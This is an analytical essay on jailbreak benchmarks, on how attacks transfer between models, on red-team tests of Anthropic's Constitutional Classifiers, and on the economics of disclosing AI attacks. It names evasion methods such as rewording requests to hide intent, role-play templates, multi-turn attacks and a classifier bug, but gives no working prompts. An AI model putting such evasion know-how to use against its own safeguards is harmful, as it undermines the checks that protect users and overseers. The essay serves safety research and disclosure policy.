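Two public collections have dominated research on jailbreaks. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, 16 methods for disguising them, and a classifier for judging the replies. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and a public repository of working prompts. Anyone who submits an attack to JailbreakBench must include the prompts so that others can reproduce the result. Its designers judged that open release would do more good than harm.

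*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) shows how a list like this can be used in training. The researchers disguised HarmBench requests in several ways and collected cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This gave them between 830 and 1,330 training examples. They also used HarmBench to choose among the trained models, so a good HarmBench score would have been weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. They rightly measured that resistance on two other datasets.

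HarmBench's plain requests are no longer a demanding test. AIMS's *HarmBench* page, from a Stanford lab, lists results for 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. These results come from a leaderboard that sends each request openly, without the 16 disguises, so they show that current models recognise HarmBench's requests but not that they resist jailbreaks.

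Even that recognition may be shallow. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) reworded the requests in three public collections to remove openly alarming language, then tested the original and reworded versions on ten models.

| Collection | Success rate, original wording | Success rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

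The true gap could be smaller, because a language model judged whether each reply was both unsafe and practical, and rewording may have slightly changed the meaning of some requests. But it would have to be much smaller for the original scores to be accurate. Golchin and Wetter also found that the collections contain many similar requests. At a fairly loose threshold for similarity, only about 11 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A developer who fixes a model's response to one such request therefore often fixes its responses to dozens.

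JailbreakBench's 100 requests remain useful as goals for new attacks. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tried them on ten models using automated multi-turn conversations. Of the 100 requests, 79 succeeded against at least eight models, and 19 of those succeeded against all ten. Only three failed against half the models or more. A list of harmful goals therefore stays useful longer than a list of prompts, as long as people keep developing new attacks to pursue those goals.

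Safeguard classifiers can also memorise a list. *GuardNet* (2026) tested a detector called protectai-v2 using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The detector scored 1 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0 on requests from JailbreakBench that it had not seen. Memorisation may not fully explain the difference, because JailbreakBench's requests are plainly harmful but undisguised, and a detector trained to spot tricks may not flag them.

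Publishing a judge creates a related problem, because a developer can tune her model to score well on it. HarmBench's classifier already makes large errors. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared its labels with human labels on Llama 3's replies to an automated attack. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes, most of them fake news or fake reviews. Under the human labels, Llama 2 and Llama 3 had similar attack success rates, 4.2 and 5.0 percent. HarmBench's classifier made Llama 3 look more robust than Llama 2, while OpenAI's moderation tool made it look less robust.

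MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private partly to slow this wear. Maple and colleagues applied eleven jailbreaks to 264 harmful requests and sent both versions to eight open-weight models. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent on the plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack. Role-play and templates worked best, drawing unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, while encoding tricks and small changes to the text stayed below 15 percent. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

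Those three models may have learned to recognise well-known jailbreaks and refuse anything similar. They may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automated judge may have misclassified their replies. Maple and colleagues can't tell which. In a set of replies that people had labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. At that rate, it would have called at least 37.9 percent of all replies in the benchmark unsafe, about twice the figure reported. Its error rate must therefore have been lower in the benchmark, but by an unknown amount.

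The benchmark's overall figures are rough, but some of its attacks clearly still work years later. All of the attacks came from earlier publications and community submissions. A private test set provides no information about attacks that nobody has published yet.

### Attacks that transfer to other models

An attack published against one model may also work on others whose developers had no warning. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models in all 380 possible pairings of an attacked model and a different target. Whenever two models processed text in very similar ways, strong jailbreaks for one worked on the other. Some less similar pairs also shared strong jailbreaks.

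Among early chatbots, attacks built on one model often worked on others. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), researchers in 2023 used two small open models to build prompts that succeeded more than 45 percent of the time on Claude 1 and GPT-4, and more than 85 percent of the time on GPT-3.5. Rates on newer models are lower but still substantial. In *JailBound* (2026), researchers used one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, to prepare attacks, which they then sent unchanged to other companies' models.

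| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.2% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 43.9% |

An attacker who needs an answer from only one of the three commercial models succeeds more often than these figures suggest. If successes on the three were independent, at least one model would answer about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.792 × 0.705 × 0.638). Attacks that fool one model probably tend to fool the others, which would lower the figure, but not below the 36.2 percent for Gemini alone.

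Success also depends on which attack is used. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared published attacks, and the most transferable one succeeded about 43 percent of the time on models other than the one it was built for.

Attacks tend to transfer better from well-guarded models to weaker ones than the other way around, as CAISI also found in its prompt injection contest. In *CCJA* (2025), attacks built on Llama 2 and Llama 3 lost no more than 5 percent of their success when used on the less guarded Mistral and Vicuna, while attacks transferred in the other direction typically lost about 20 percent. These are old models, but if the pattern still holds, publishing a jailbreak for the best-defended model on the market does the most harm to other models, whose developers may need a fix more than the developer who gets credit for one.

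Transfer also helps defenders, because a developer can test her own model with an attack published against a rival's. The publication must include the prompt or enough of the method to rebuild it, because she can learn little about her own model just from knowing that an attack worked on another.

### When a published success favours the defender

Publishing an attack helps the defender most when the fix also stops variants of it, arrives before many people have used the attack, and reaches every vulnerable model. These conditions are strict, as an example with invented numbers shows.

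Suppose that five groups are secretly using a jailbreak and would continue for a year if nobody published it. That makes 5 × 52 = 260 group-weeks of misuse. Publication brings in 195 more groups. The developer releases a fix after t weeks that divides the attack's success rate by c, and misuse falls in proportion. The total over the year is then

200t + 200(52 − t)/c.

| What happens | Group-weeks of misuse |
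|---|---|
| Nobody publishes the attack | 260 |
| Publication, fix after 1 week, 240-fold cut | 243 |
| Publication, fix after 1 week, 15-fold cut | 880 |
| Publication, fix after 4 weeks, 240-fold cut | 840 |
| Publication, but an equally useful model stays unfixed | 10,400 |

Peng and colleagues measured the two cuts, one for attacks of the same kind and one for unseen variants. With the larger cut and a fix within a week, publication leads to slightly less misuse than silence, but with the smaller cut it more than triples misuse. These figures are biased towards publication because they ignore attackers who keep retrying after the fix.

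The result changes if the attack is already common. If 150 of the 200 groups were using it before publication, silence would allow 7,800 group-weeks of use, and publishing would be far better even with a 15-fold cut, as long as the fix reached every useful model. Publication is therefore easier to justify for a jailbreak already circulating on forums than for one that a single tester has just found.

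Getting a fix to every model is the hardest condition to meet. Davies reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and no fix reaches the copies already in use.

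## Publishing attacks that failed

Publishing a failed attack can save attackers and developers some searching and gives some evidence of how strong a defence is, though there is nothing in it for attackers to copy or developers to repair. No study appears to have directly measured how publishing failed attacks on a model changes what attackers and defenders do next. The closest evidence comes from an online game whose players could read every attack made against them. The numerical models here therefore use invented figures and are only illustrations.

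### How much searching a list of failures saves

Suppose that 100 attacks might work against a chatbot and that 5 of them do. A searcher who doesn't know which ones work tries them in random order and stops at the first success. With N candidates, of which k work, he needs on average

(N + 1)/(k + 1)

tries. The k working attacks split the N − k failures into k + 1 groups: those he would try before the first success, those between the first and the second, and so on. By symmetry, each group has the same average size, (N − k)/(k + 1). He works through the first group and then makes one more try, which gives the formula.

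With 100 candidates and 5 working attacks, a searcher needs an average of 101/6, or 16.8, tries to find one that works. If someone publishes 60 of the failures, 40 candidates remain and the average drops to 41/6, or 6.8. The list saves only 10 tries because the searcher would usually have succeeded before reaching most of the 60. With k working attacks, each published failure saves 1/(k + 1) of a try, so a list saves the most when few attacks work. If only one attack worked, the same list would save 30 tries.

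The list of failed attacks saves an honest tester who stops at the first success exactly as much work as it saves an attacker. It saves more for a developer who wants to find every hole. She doesn't know how many attacks work, so without the list she would have to try all 100. With it, she can skip the 60 that failed, provided they still fail against the current version of her model.

Who gains from publication also depends on who already has the list. Suppose now that only one of the 100 attacks works and that an attacker tries one a day. A tester may also be trying one a day, starting on the same day, and the developer releases a fix 30 days after the tester finds the working attack. The table gives how many days, on average, the attacker can use the working attack.

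| Who is testing | Failures kept private | 60 failures published |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, over one year | 314.5 | 344.5 |
| An outside tester who lacks the list | 35.7 | 30.1 |
| The developer's own tester, who has the list | 13.2 | 30.1 |

Publishing failed attacks helps when an outside tester would otherwise repeat the work, because a shorter search leaves the tester less time to fall far behind the attacker. It does harm when nobody is working towards a fix, adding 30 days to the 314.5 the attacker would have had anyway. It also does harm when the developer's tester already has the list of failed attacks and the attacker doesn't. Publication then adds only about 17 days, but this more than doubles the attacker's time. This case is probably common, since developers normally see their own testers' results.

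A list of failed attacks also lowers the attacker's risk of getting caught, because he can skip the attacks on it. Suppose again that 5 of the 100 attacks work, and that each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of leading to a ban. The attacker then has about a 36 percent chance of succeeding before the developer bans his account. If 60 of the failures are published and he skips them, his chance rises to about 61 percent.

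### Near-misses as clues

A failed attack can show where to look next, although the search model treats the candidates as unrelated. *Data Sentinel*'s attackers, for example, made rapid progress once a few attempts had partly succeeded. *FORK* (2026) describes an automated attacker that takes notes on its attempts. After a near-miss, it is told to record the single step that stopped the strongest unsuccessful attempt. After other failures, it is told to describe the failure narrowly and not to treat one rejection as proof that a whole approach is hopeless.

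The instructions also distinguish two reasons an attack can fail. If it would work without the guardrail, the attacker should find a better disguise, and if not, he should try something else. Publishing which component stopped the attack would therefore save him an experiment.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether people learn from failures in this way. It studies Tensor Trust, a game in which each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model. Players attack other accounts by sending text that tries to make the model reply "access granted". The game showed every player the full text of each attack on their account, the model's reply and the outcome. Its database holds 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, including failed attacks. Of the attacks on other players, 7.9 percent succeeded.

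In a near-miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other text, so the game counted the attack as a failure. Chen and colleagues checked whether players who received an attack sent the same text to someone else within a week.

| Result of the attack | Players who reused it within a week |
|---|---|
| Succeeded | 10.0% |
| Revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Near-miss | 1.0% |
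| Failed | 0.72% |
| In circulation, but never sent to this player | 0.03% |

Players reused failed attacks more often than attacks they had never received. But the difference reversed when Chen and colleagues accounted for each attack's text and its popularity at the time, so there is no clear evidence that seeing a failed attack led players to copy it.

Near-misses are harder to interpret. Players rarely copied the exact text, but they were about as likely to use a related text after a near-miss as after a successful attack (2.2 and 2.6 percentage points more likely than after an ordinary failure). This suggests that a near-miss can point people towards a promising kind of attack. But players may also have been copying a later successful attack. After 58 percent of near-misses, the same attacker broke into the account within an hour, almost always with a different text, which the victim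 could also read. When the researchers counted only variants that nobody had used before, the increase was 2.5 points after a successful attack and 1.0 point after a near-miss, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

Failed attacks also gave defenders slightly less reason to act. Players were 3.3 percentage points more likely to change their defence within a day of a successful attack than within a day of a failed one.

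Tensor Trust was a game played for virtual money, and it ran on 2023 models that were easy to fool. Its players saw attacks that had failed against their own defence, which is different from reading a public list of failed attacks. The study also measured copying, whereas a public list would mainly help people avoid attacks that had already failed. Chen and colleagues suggest randomising what targets see after an attack, such as the full text or only a summary. A similar experiment with failed attacks could measure whether people avoid trying them.

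HackAPrompt, a 2023 prompt-hacking contest, and LLMail-Inject, a contest in which entrants tried to hijack an email assistant, also released unsuccessful entries along with successful ones. Researchers need the failures to calculate an attack success rate, which lets them compare models that were all broken at least once.

### Failures that put attackers off

An attacker may give up if he sees a record of other people's failures. Suppose a universal jailbreak is worth $20,000 to him and he values his time at $50 an hour. Finding one is then worth at most 400 hours of his work. If skilled testers have already spent 1,700 hours on the model without finding one, he has good reason to choose another target.

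A record of failed attacks has to include the hours spent on testing if it is to deter attackers. "No universal jailbreak found" won't deter an attacker who suspects that the testers spent only an afternoon on it. A record that reports only 20 hours may even attract him, because it shows that most possible attacks are still untried. A detailed list with an obvious gap, such as one that covers encodings and role-play but not long conversations, may also attract him.

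The developer who published the failures benefits even if the attacker just moves to a weaker model, but the public may not.

### What a run of failures proves

The formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

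p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, p is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

A 1 percent success rate is far from safe against an attacker who can keep retrying. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need about three million failures.

The attempts also have to be independent and representative of what real attackers will do. Three hundred rewordings of one role-play prompt may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Real attacks aren't a random sample, because attackers choose the approach they think most likely to work, drop it if it fails, and build on whatever came close. A bound based on past attempts doesn't cover an attack that somebody designs later.

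For universal jailbreaks, it is often better to count people than attempts, since each tester may send thousands of messages while developing one idea. If 183 testers all fail, then by the rule of three, no more than about 1.6 percent of similar people could succeed. A new group of 339 could still include five people able to do it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Those two numbers come from Anthropic's tests of its safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers. A language model writes the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the answer as the protected model produces it.

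*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417). The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer them all.

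The testers submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave, but nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no single report answered more than five questions, and the most successful tester answered six by combining several reports.

The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a single universal jailbreak counted as success, because a jailbreak that gets some of the questions answered already reveals a worrying gap. His point applies to any record of failed attacks. Recording only "universal jailbreak: none" would hide the nine reports. Sharma and colleagues published the full range of results, and Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks.

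The details matter in other ways too:

- This version refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so the testers had failed to break a system that nobody would deploy.
- One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. It had actually exploited a bug that let through up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.
- The best reports mostly took advantage of the grading. Some reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points by volume.
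- Well-known universal jailbreaks, such as many-shot prompting, were absent from the successful attacks. The paper doesn't say how often anyone tried them, so their absence is weaker evidence than a count of failures would be.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two. Anthropic judged one a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four winning entries shared $55,000.

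The public result is consistent with the first test, because 183 failures could not rule out a success rate as low as one in 339, although the questions and conditions differed. The first test therefore did not show that universal jailbreaks were impossible. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could study them.

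Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for four systems. They count a vulnerability as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it gets the model to answer all eight.

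| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on messages and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic in a trial, so the other attacks failed against a system that people could use.

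Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they tested, but the counts are too small to rank the later versions. If the final version had the same vulnerability rate as the one before it, a test of 198,000 queries would find at most one vulnerability about half the time. At the first system's rate of universal jailbreaks, a test of that size would find none about a third of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

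The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the third system, but the paper also reports that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Publishing only the bounty results would have seriously misled readers, even though those results were accurate.

Anthropic doesn't treat such failures as proof of safety. In June 2026, when thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the company still said testers would probably find one eventually.

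### What silence means

If publishing failed attacks makes a developer look good, customers may wonder about a developer who publishes nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why customers might assume the worst.

Suppose each developer knows how well her model withstood testing, on a scale from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally likely. She can withhold her score but can't lie about it. If everyone stays silent, customers assume the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can safely infer from a developer's silence that her model did badly.

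The argument fails if customers don't know whether a developer has any results. Suppose that half of all developers haven't tested their models. A developer with a poor score can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no score. The process stops when the average score of silent developers' models, tested or not, equals the lowest published score, which here is about 41. Developers who know they scored below that publish nothing, and customers treat silence as a score of 41.

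It also fails if publishing harms developers, who may reasonably fear that a list of failures will help attackers. If they expect publishing to hurt them as much as losing 10 points would, those with scores below 20 keep quiet, and customers can't tell a score of 19 from a score of 2. Many customers may also never notice that a result is missing, so they won't infer anything from its absence.

The assumption that nobody can lie is the weakest one here, because a developer can mislead people with true results. Suppose 1 percent of attacks on a model succeed, and a developer runs 20 tests of 50 attempts each. Each test has about a 60 percent chance of recording no successes, so about 12 of the 20 will record none. If she publishes only those, readers see about 600 failures and no successes, and they conclude from the rule of three that the success rate is below 0.5 percent, when it is actually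 1 percent.

She could also choose easy tests, such as static attacks, which almost never succeeded against some defences that adaptive attacks later broke. Or she could use a loose definition of failure. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't check without seeing the prompts and the answers.

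Academic researchers who develop attacks have the opposite incentive, because a paper about an attack that worked is easier to publish. If they leave out the models that resisted, the literature makes models look weaker than they are. This may be one reason Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on attacks that copy a model using its answers, recommends that researchers report negative results and test their attacks against current defences. The newsletter essay *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* recommends reporting negative results from evaluations in general, as long as the method was sound and readers get enough context to interpret the failure.

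A developer can make selective reporting much harder by announcing her tests in advance, including the number of attempts and the definition of success, and then publishing the total for every test. She could do this without publishing any prompts. In the example with 20 tests, readers would see about 10 successes in 1,000 attempts.

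## The argument that publication helps defence, premise by premise

A developer who publishes only totals tells attackers very little. Publishing the attacks themselves needs a further argument, that the knowledge will help defenders more than attackers. Its usual form comes from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws in software after giving the vendor time to prepare a fix. It has five premises:

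1. Attackers already have the knowledge or soon will.
2. Defenders don't yet have it.
3. Defenders can use it.
4. An effective fix exists.
5. The fix reaches the people at risk before the attack spreads.

AI researchers borrowed the argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how critics replied using terms from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them complained that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, when a month or so is common for software flaws.

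Shevlane and Dafoe answer that the premises may hold in one field and fail in another. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. Their main examples are systems that imitate people, such as the one criminals used to clone a chief executive's voice for a telephone fraud. People recognise colleagues by their voices, and nobody can patch that habit. A jailbreak is closer to a software flaw because the product's maker can work on fixing it, though the fix is rarely complete.

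### Four kinds of disclosure

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that can't both be right in every situation. Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. Swire, a legal scholar, asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and named the four combinations of high and low benefit to each side.

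| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Attacks on language models can fall into any of the four cases. A role-play prompt from 2023 that everyone already has is in the public domain. A jailbreak that criminals trade but developers have overlooked fits the open source case. If a developer already knows about a new universal jailbreak and is working on a fix, publishing it resembles the military case. A new prompt injection that works on many companies' agents fits the information sharing case, because those companies need to know about it but publishing it would also inform attackers.

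Swire also explained why secrecy tends to protect an army better than it protects software. A hidden defence is most effective against the first attack. An attacker who can easily try again and learn from each attempt soon discovers it. Firewalls, mass-market programs and encryption all face attackers of this kind.

In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, an exchange on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected to one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run any program as often as he needs. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program is on someone else's computer and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. A chatbot on its developer's servers falls between these two cases. An attacker can usually send it many messages, but bans and monitoring make repeated probing harder, so secrecy regains some of its value.

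### Attackers already know, or soon will

Security researchers have tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) covers more than 2,600 software flaws and puts the overall rediscovery rate at 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for Android. Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 9 percent. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

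Whether such rates are high enough depends on the harm that follows. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor announces it together with a fix, and attackers exploit the machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of this C_pub. If she keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If an attacker finds it, he and his associates first exploit it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, and the public phase follows once somebody notices. With p for the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting lowers the expected cost only if

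p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret exploitation does a fifth as much harm as public exploitation, the rediscovery rate p has to exceed 83 percent. At a rate of 12.7 percent, secret exploitation would have to do almost seven times as much harm as public exploitation. Rescorla expected it to do less harm, because far fewer attackers take part before a flaw becomes public.

The measured rates may be too low for this purpose, since an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to tell anyone. A critic on another mailing list also told Rescorla that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and that nobody had studied it enough.

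Rescorla's result changes for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. He assumed that a fix and a public announcement come out together, so every repair brings a wave of attacks on unrepaired machines. A developer who hosts her model can repair it without announcing anything, so C_pub largely disappears. Telling her about an attack is then worthwhile even if rediscovery is unlikely, but the formula no longer gives a reason to tell anyone else.

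Nobody seems to have counted how often jailbreaks are rediscovered, and the count would depend on what qualifies as the same jailbreak. Two testers will almost never write identical prompts, but both may well think of role-play. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks also relied on familiar strategies. It is therefore safer to assume that attackers know a general method than that they have a specific prompt that took an expert 30 hours to build.

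Attackers also differ in how much they gain from publication. It helps most those who can apply an attack but couldn't have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a ready-made prompt widens this group to include anyone who can paste text into a chat window, and publishing a new principle widens it to include skilled attackers who would never have had the idea. Even if intelligence agencies probably know an attack already, Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider all possible attackers, most of whom have much less talent and computing power.

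They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish. A researcher should instead ask which decision she would want the whole field to make.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied when a government should release information that terrorists might use. A simplified version of their model shows how much prior knowledge the argument needs. Suppose that an attacker knows about a weakness with probability k, and that an attack on it succeeds with probability s. After publication he certainly knows, but the defender uses the information to lower the success rate to s′. The risk falls if s′ < ks, or

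k > s′/s.

If the fix cuts the attack's success rate by 90 percent, publication helps the defender if the attacker is more than 10 percent likely to have known the attack already. If the fix cuts the rate by half, that probability must exceed 50 percent. Until there is a fix, s′ equals s, so publication doesn't help at any value of k. With many attackers, k is the share who already know the attack.

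Outsiders can't easily estimate k. Shapiro and Siegel suggest checking whether a weakness is easy to observe or turns up in an internet search. That works for chemical tankers on a railway line, but much less well for a jailbreak that circulates in a private group. Swire thought enthusiasts for openness implicitly treat security like an efficient stock market, in which prices already reflect even secret information. A post on the security blog Shostack + Friends disputed this and described three separate markets: a public one, a restricted one for official sharing, and an underground one. A jailbreak can be well known in the underground market while the developer and most attackers have never heard of it.

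### Defenders lack the knowledge and can use it

One of Shapiro and Siegel's examples is a system that checked visitors' fingerprints at the US border. Using performance data from a government website, the researchers Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja found that a terrorist could slip through by deliberately degrading his fingerprints. Their remedy, asking for more fingers whenever the prints were poor, worked even against someone who knew exactly how the system operated. The programme's managers had never considered the trick, so they would not have known which outside experts to consult in private.

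Shapiro and Siegel generalise from cases like this with a model in which a government and a terrorist group both search for weaknesses. Information released by the government speeds up both searches. The group may find a more valuable target if it searches longer, but it spends resources and gives the government time to repair what the group would have attacked. At some point the group stops and attacks the best target it has found.

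If the government finds and repairs weaknesses much faster than the group finds them, releasing information makes long searches pointless for the group. The group then attacks early and seldom hits the most valuable targets. If the group searches much faster, any release does harm. Shapiro and Siegel considered this case highly unlikely, because small groups in hiding can do little research while the government can draw on analysts from across society.

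People who jailbreak chatbots face fewer obstacles. Many are hobbyists who work openly and share what they learn, and attackers can run automated searches as easily as developers can. The model also assumes a limited number of weaknesses, so the government eventually finds them all. A developer can't count on finding every weakness, because a new wording may get past a repaired safeguard.

She may not need the public's help either. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the defender is a large technology company, its own staff are often the people most likely to discover an attack. The leading AI developers fit this description, since they already pay for thousands of hours of testing. But a small firm that builds a customer service agent on another company's model may have no testers at all. Although it can't retrain the model, it can respond to a published attack by adding a filter, removing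 the agent's access to sensitive files or requiring a person to approve each payment.

Even where the developer lacks the knowledge, a private report may be enough. Shapiro and Siegel distinguish general information, which outsiders can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information about a weakness somebody has already found. Selective sharing works better for target-specific information, because officials know whom to inform, whereas they can't tell who would make good use of general information. A jailbreak is target-specific in this sense.

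Shapiro and Siegel see one large gap in selective sharing, which is that the owner of a weak target may not want to pay for protection if most of the harm would fall on others. American power companies kept few spares for their customised transformers, although replacing one could take months. The industry began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had described the problem. After the September 2001 attacks, regulators did not require nuclear plants to prepare for some weapons, because the industry thought the defences too expensive. Published government reports later helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

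AI developers have a similar incentive problem. If someone uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers most of the harm. Publicity might push a reluctant developer to act, but there is little evidence of this from software. Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors write safer programs, and found some anecdotes in which it had no effect. Publicity can also create pressure without revealing the working prompt. The articles about transformers did so by showing that a problem existed and that the owners had neglected it.

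### An effective fix exists

Software suits the argument well because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. They contrast this with a discovery about door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He knew of no simple and fully effective countermeasure except to give up master keys and their convenience.

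Prompt injection is more like the master key than a coding error, because it exploits agents' ability to act on what they read, which is part of what makes them useful. Agents that plan every step before reading untrusted material are safer, but they can do fewer jobs.

A partial fix can still be valuable, depending on how the attacker profits. Suppose an attack works half the time and a new filter stops 90 percent of the successes, leaving a 5 percent success rate.

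- **Prompt injection.** An attacker who sends his hidden instructions to the agents of 1,000 people now compromises 50 of them instead of 500. The filter has protected 450 people.
- **Jailbreak.** An attacker who needs one answer now needs 20 attempts on average instead of two. The filter has cost him a few minutes, unless the developer bans him first.

An incomplete fix is a stronger reason to publish an attack when the harm is spread over many victims than when a single successful attack causes most of it.

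Each fix might also bring a product closer to having no flaws left. Rescorla tested this for ordinary software by measuring how fast people found flaws in individual releases. The rate should have dropped over time if the supply was running out, but the data could not rule out a constant rate. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004), the supply looked practically inexhaustible. Its rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical code, which gives thousands in a large product.

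Ozment (2005) was more hopeful in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, because he found signs of depletion in the operating system OpenBSD. He later replaced that analysis with one based on more data, in which depletion began later and went more slowly. Some carefully maintained software probably does improve this way over the long term, but too slowly to justify publishing any particular flaw.

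It isn't clear that depletion has any counterpart in language models. A new model may revive an old weakness, and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. But Peng and colleagues' work on rapid response showed that a fix for a jailbreak can cover more than the attack that prompted it. A software patch closes one hole completely, while retraining a safeguard partly closes a whole group of them. Retraining may be more useful to a defender if attackers don't quickly find what it missed.

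### The fix arrives before the attack spreads

Software vendors can distribute patches quickly, but their customers don't always install them. Rescorla cites evidence that many machines stay vulnerable months after a flaw becomes public. Owners patch faster when a worm is already spreading, as they did with Code Red.

Attackers, meanwhile, start early. A study by Browne and colleagues, which Rescorla also cites, found that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. This would mean that half of the attacks in the first four months come in the first month. The study also found relatively few intrusions when only a description was available, and a dramatic increase once someone released a tool. A jailbreak prompt published in full is already a tool, so attacks that use it are likely to become common without the initial slow period.

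The way a flaw becomes public also affects how attacks spread. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on flaws that researchers disclosed in full with attacks on flaws they disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. Some of the difference could reflect which flaws people chose to disclose in full, but the argument's critics would predict a difference in this direction.

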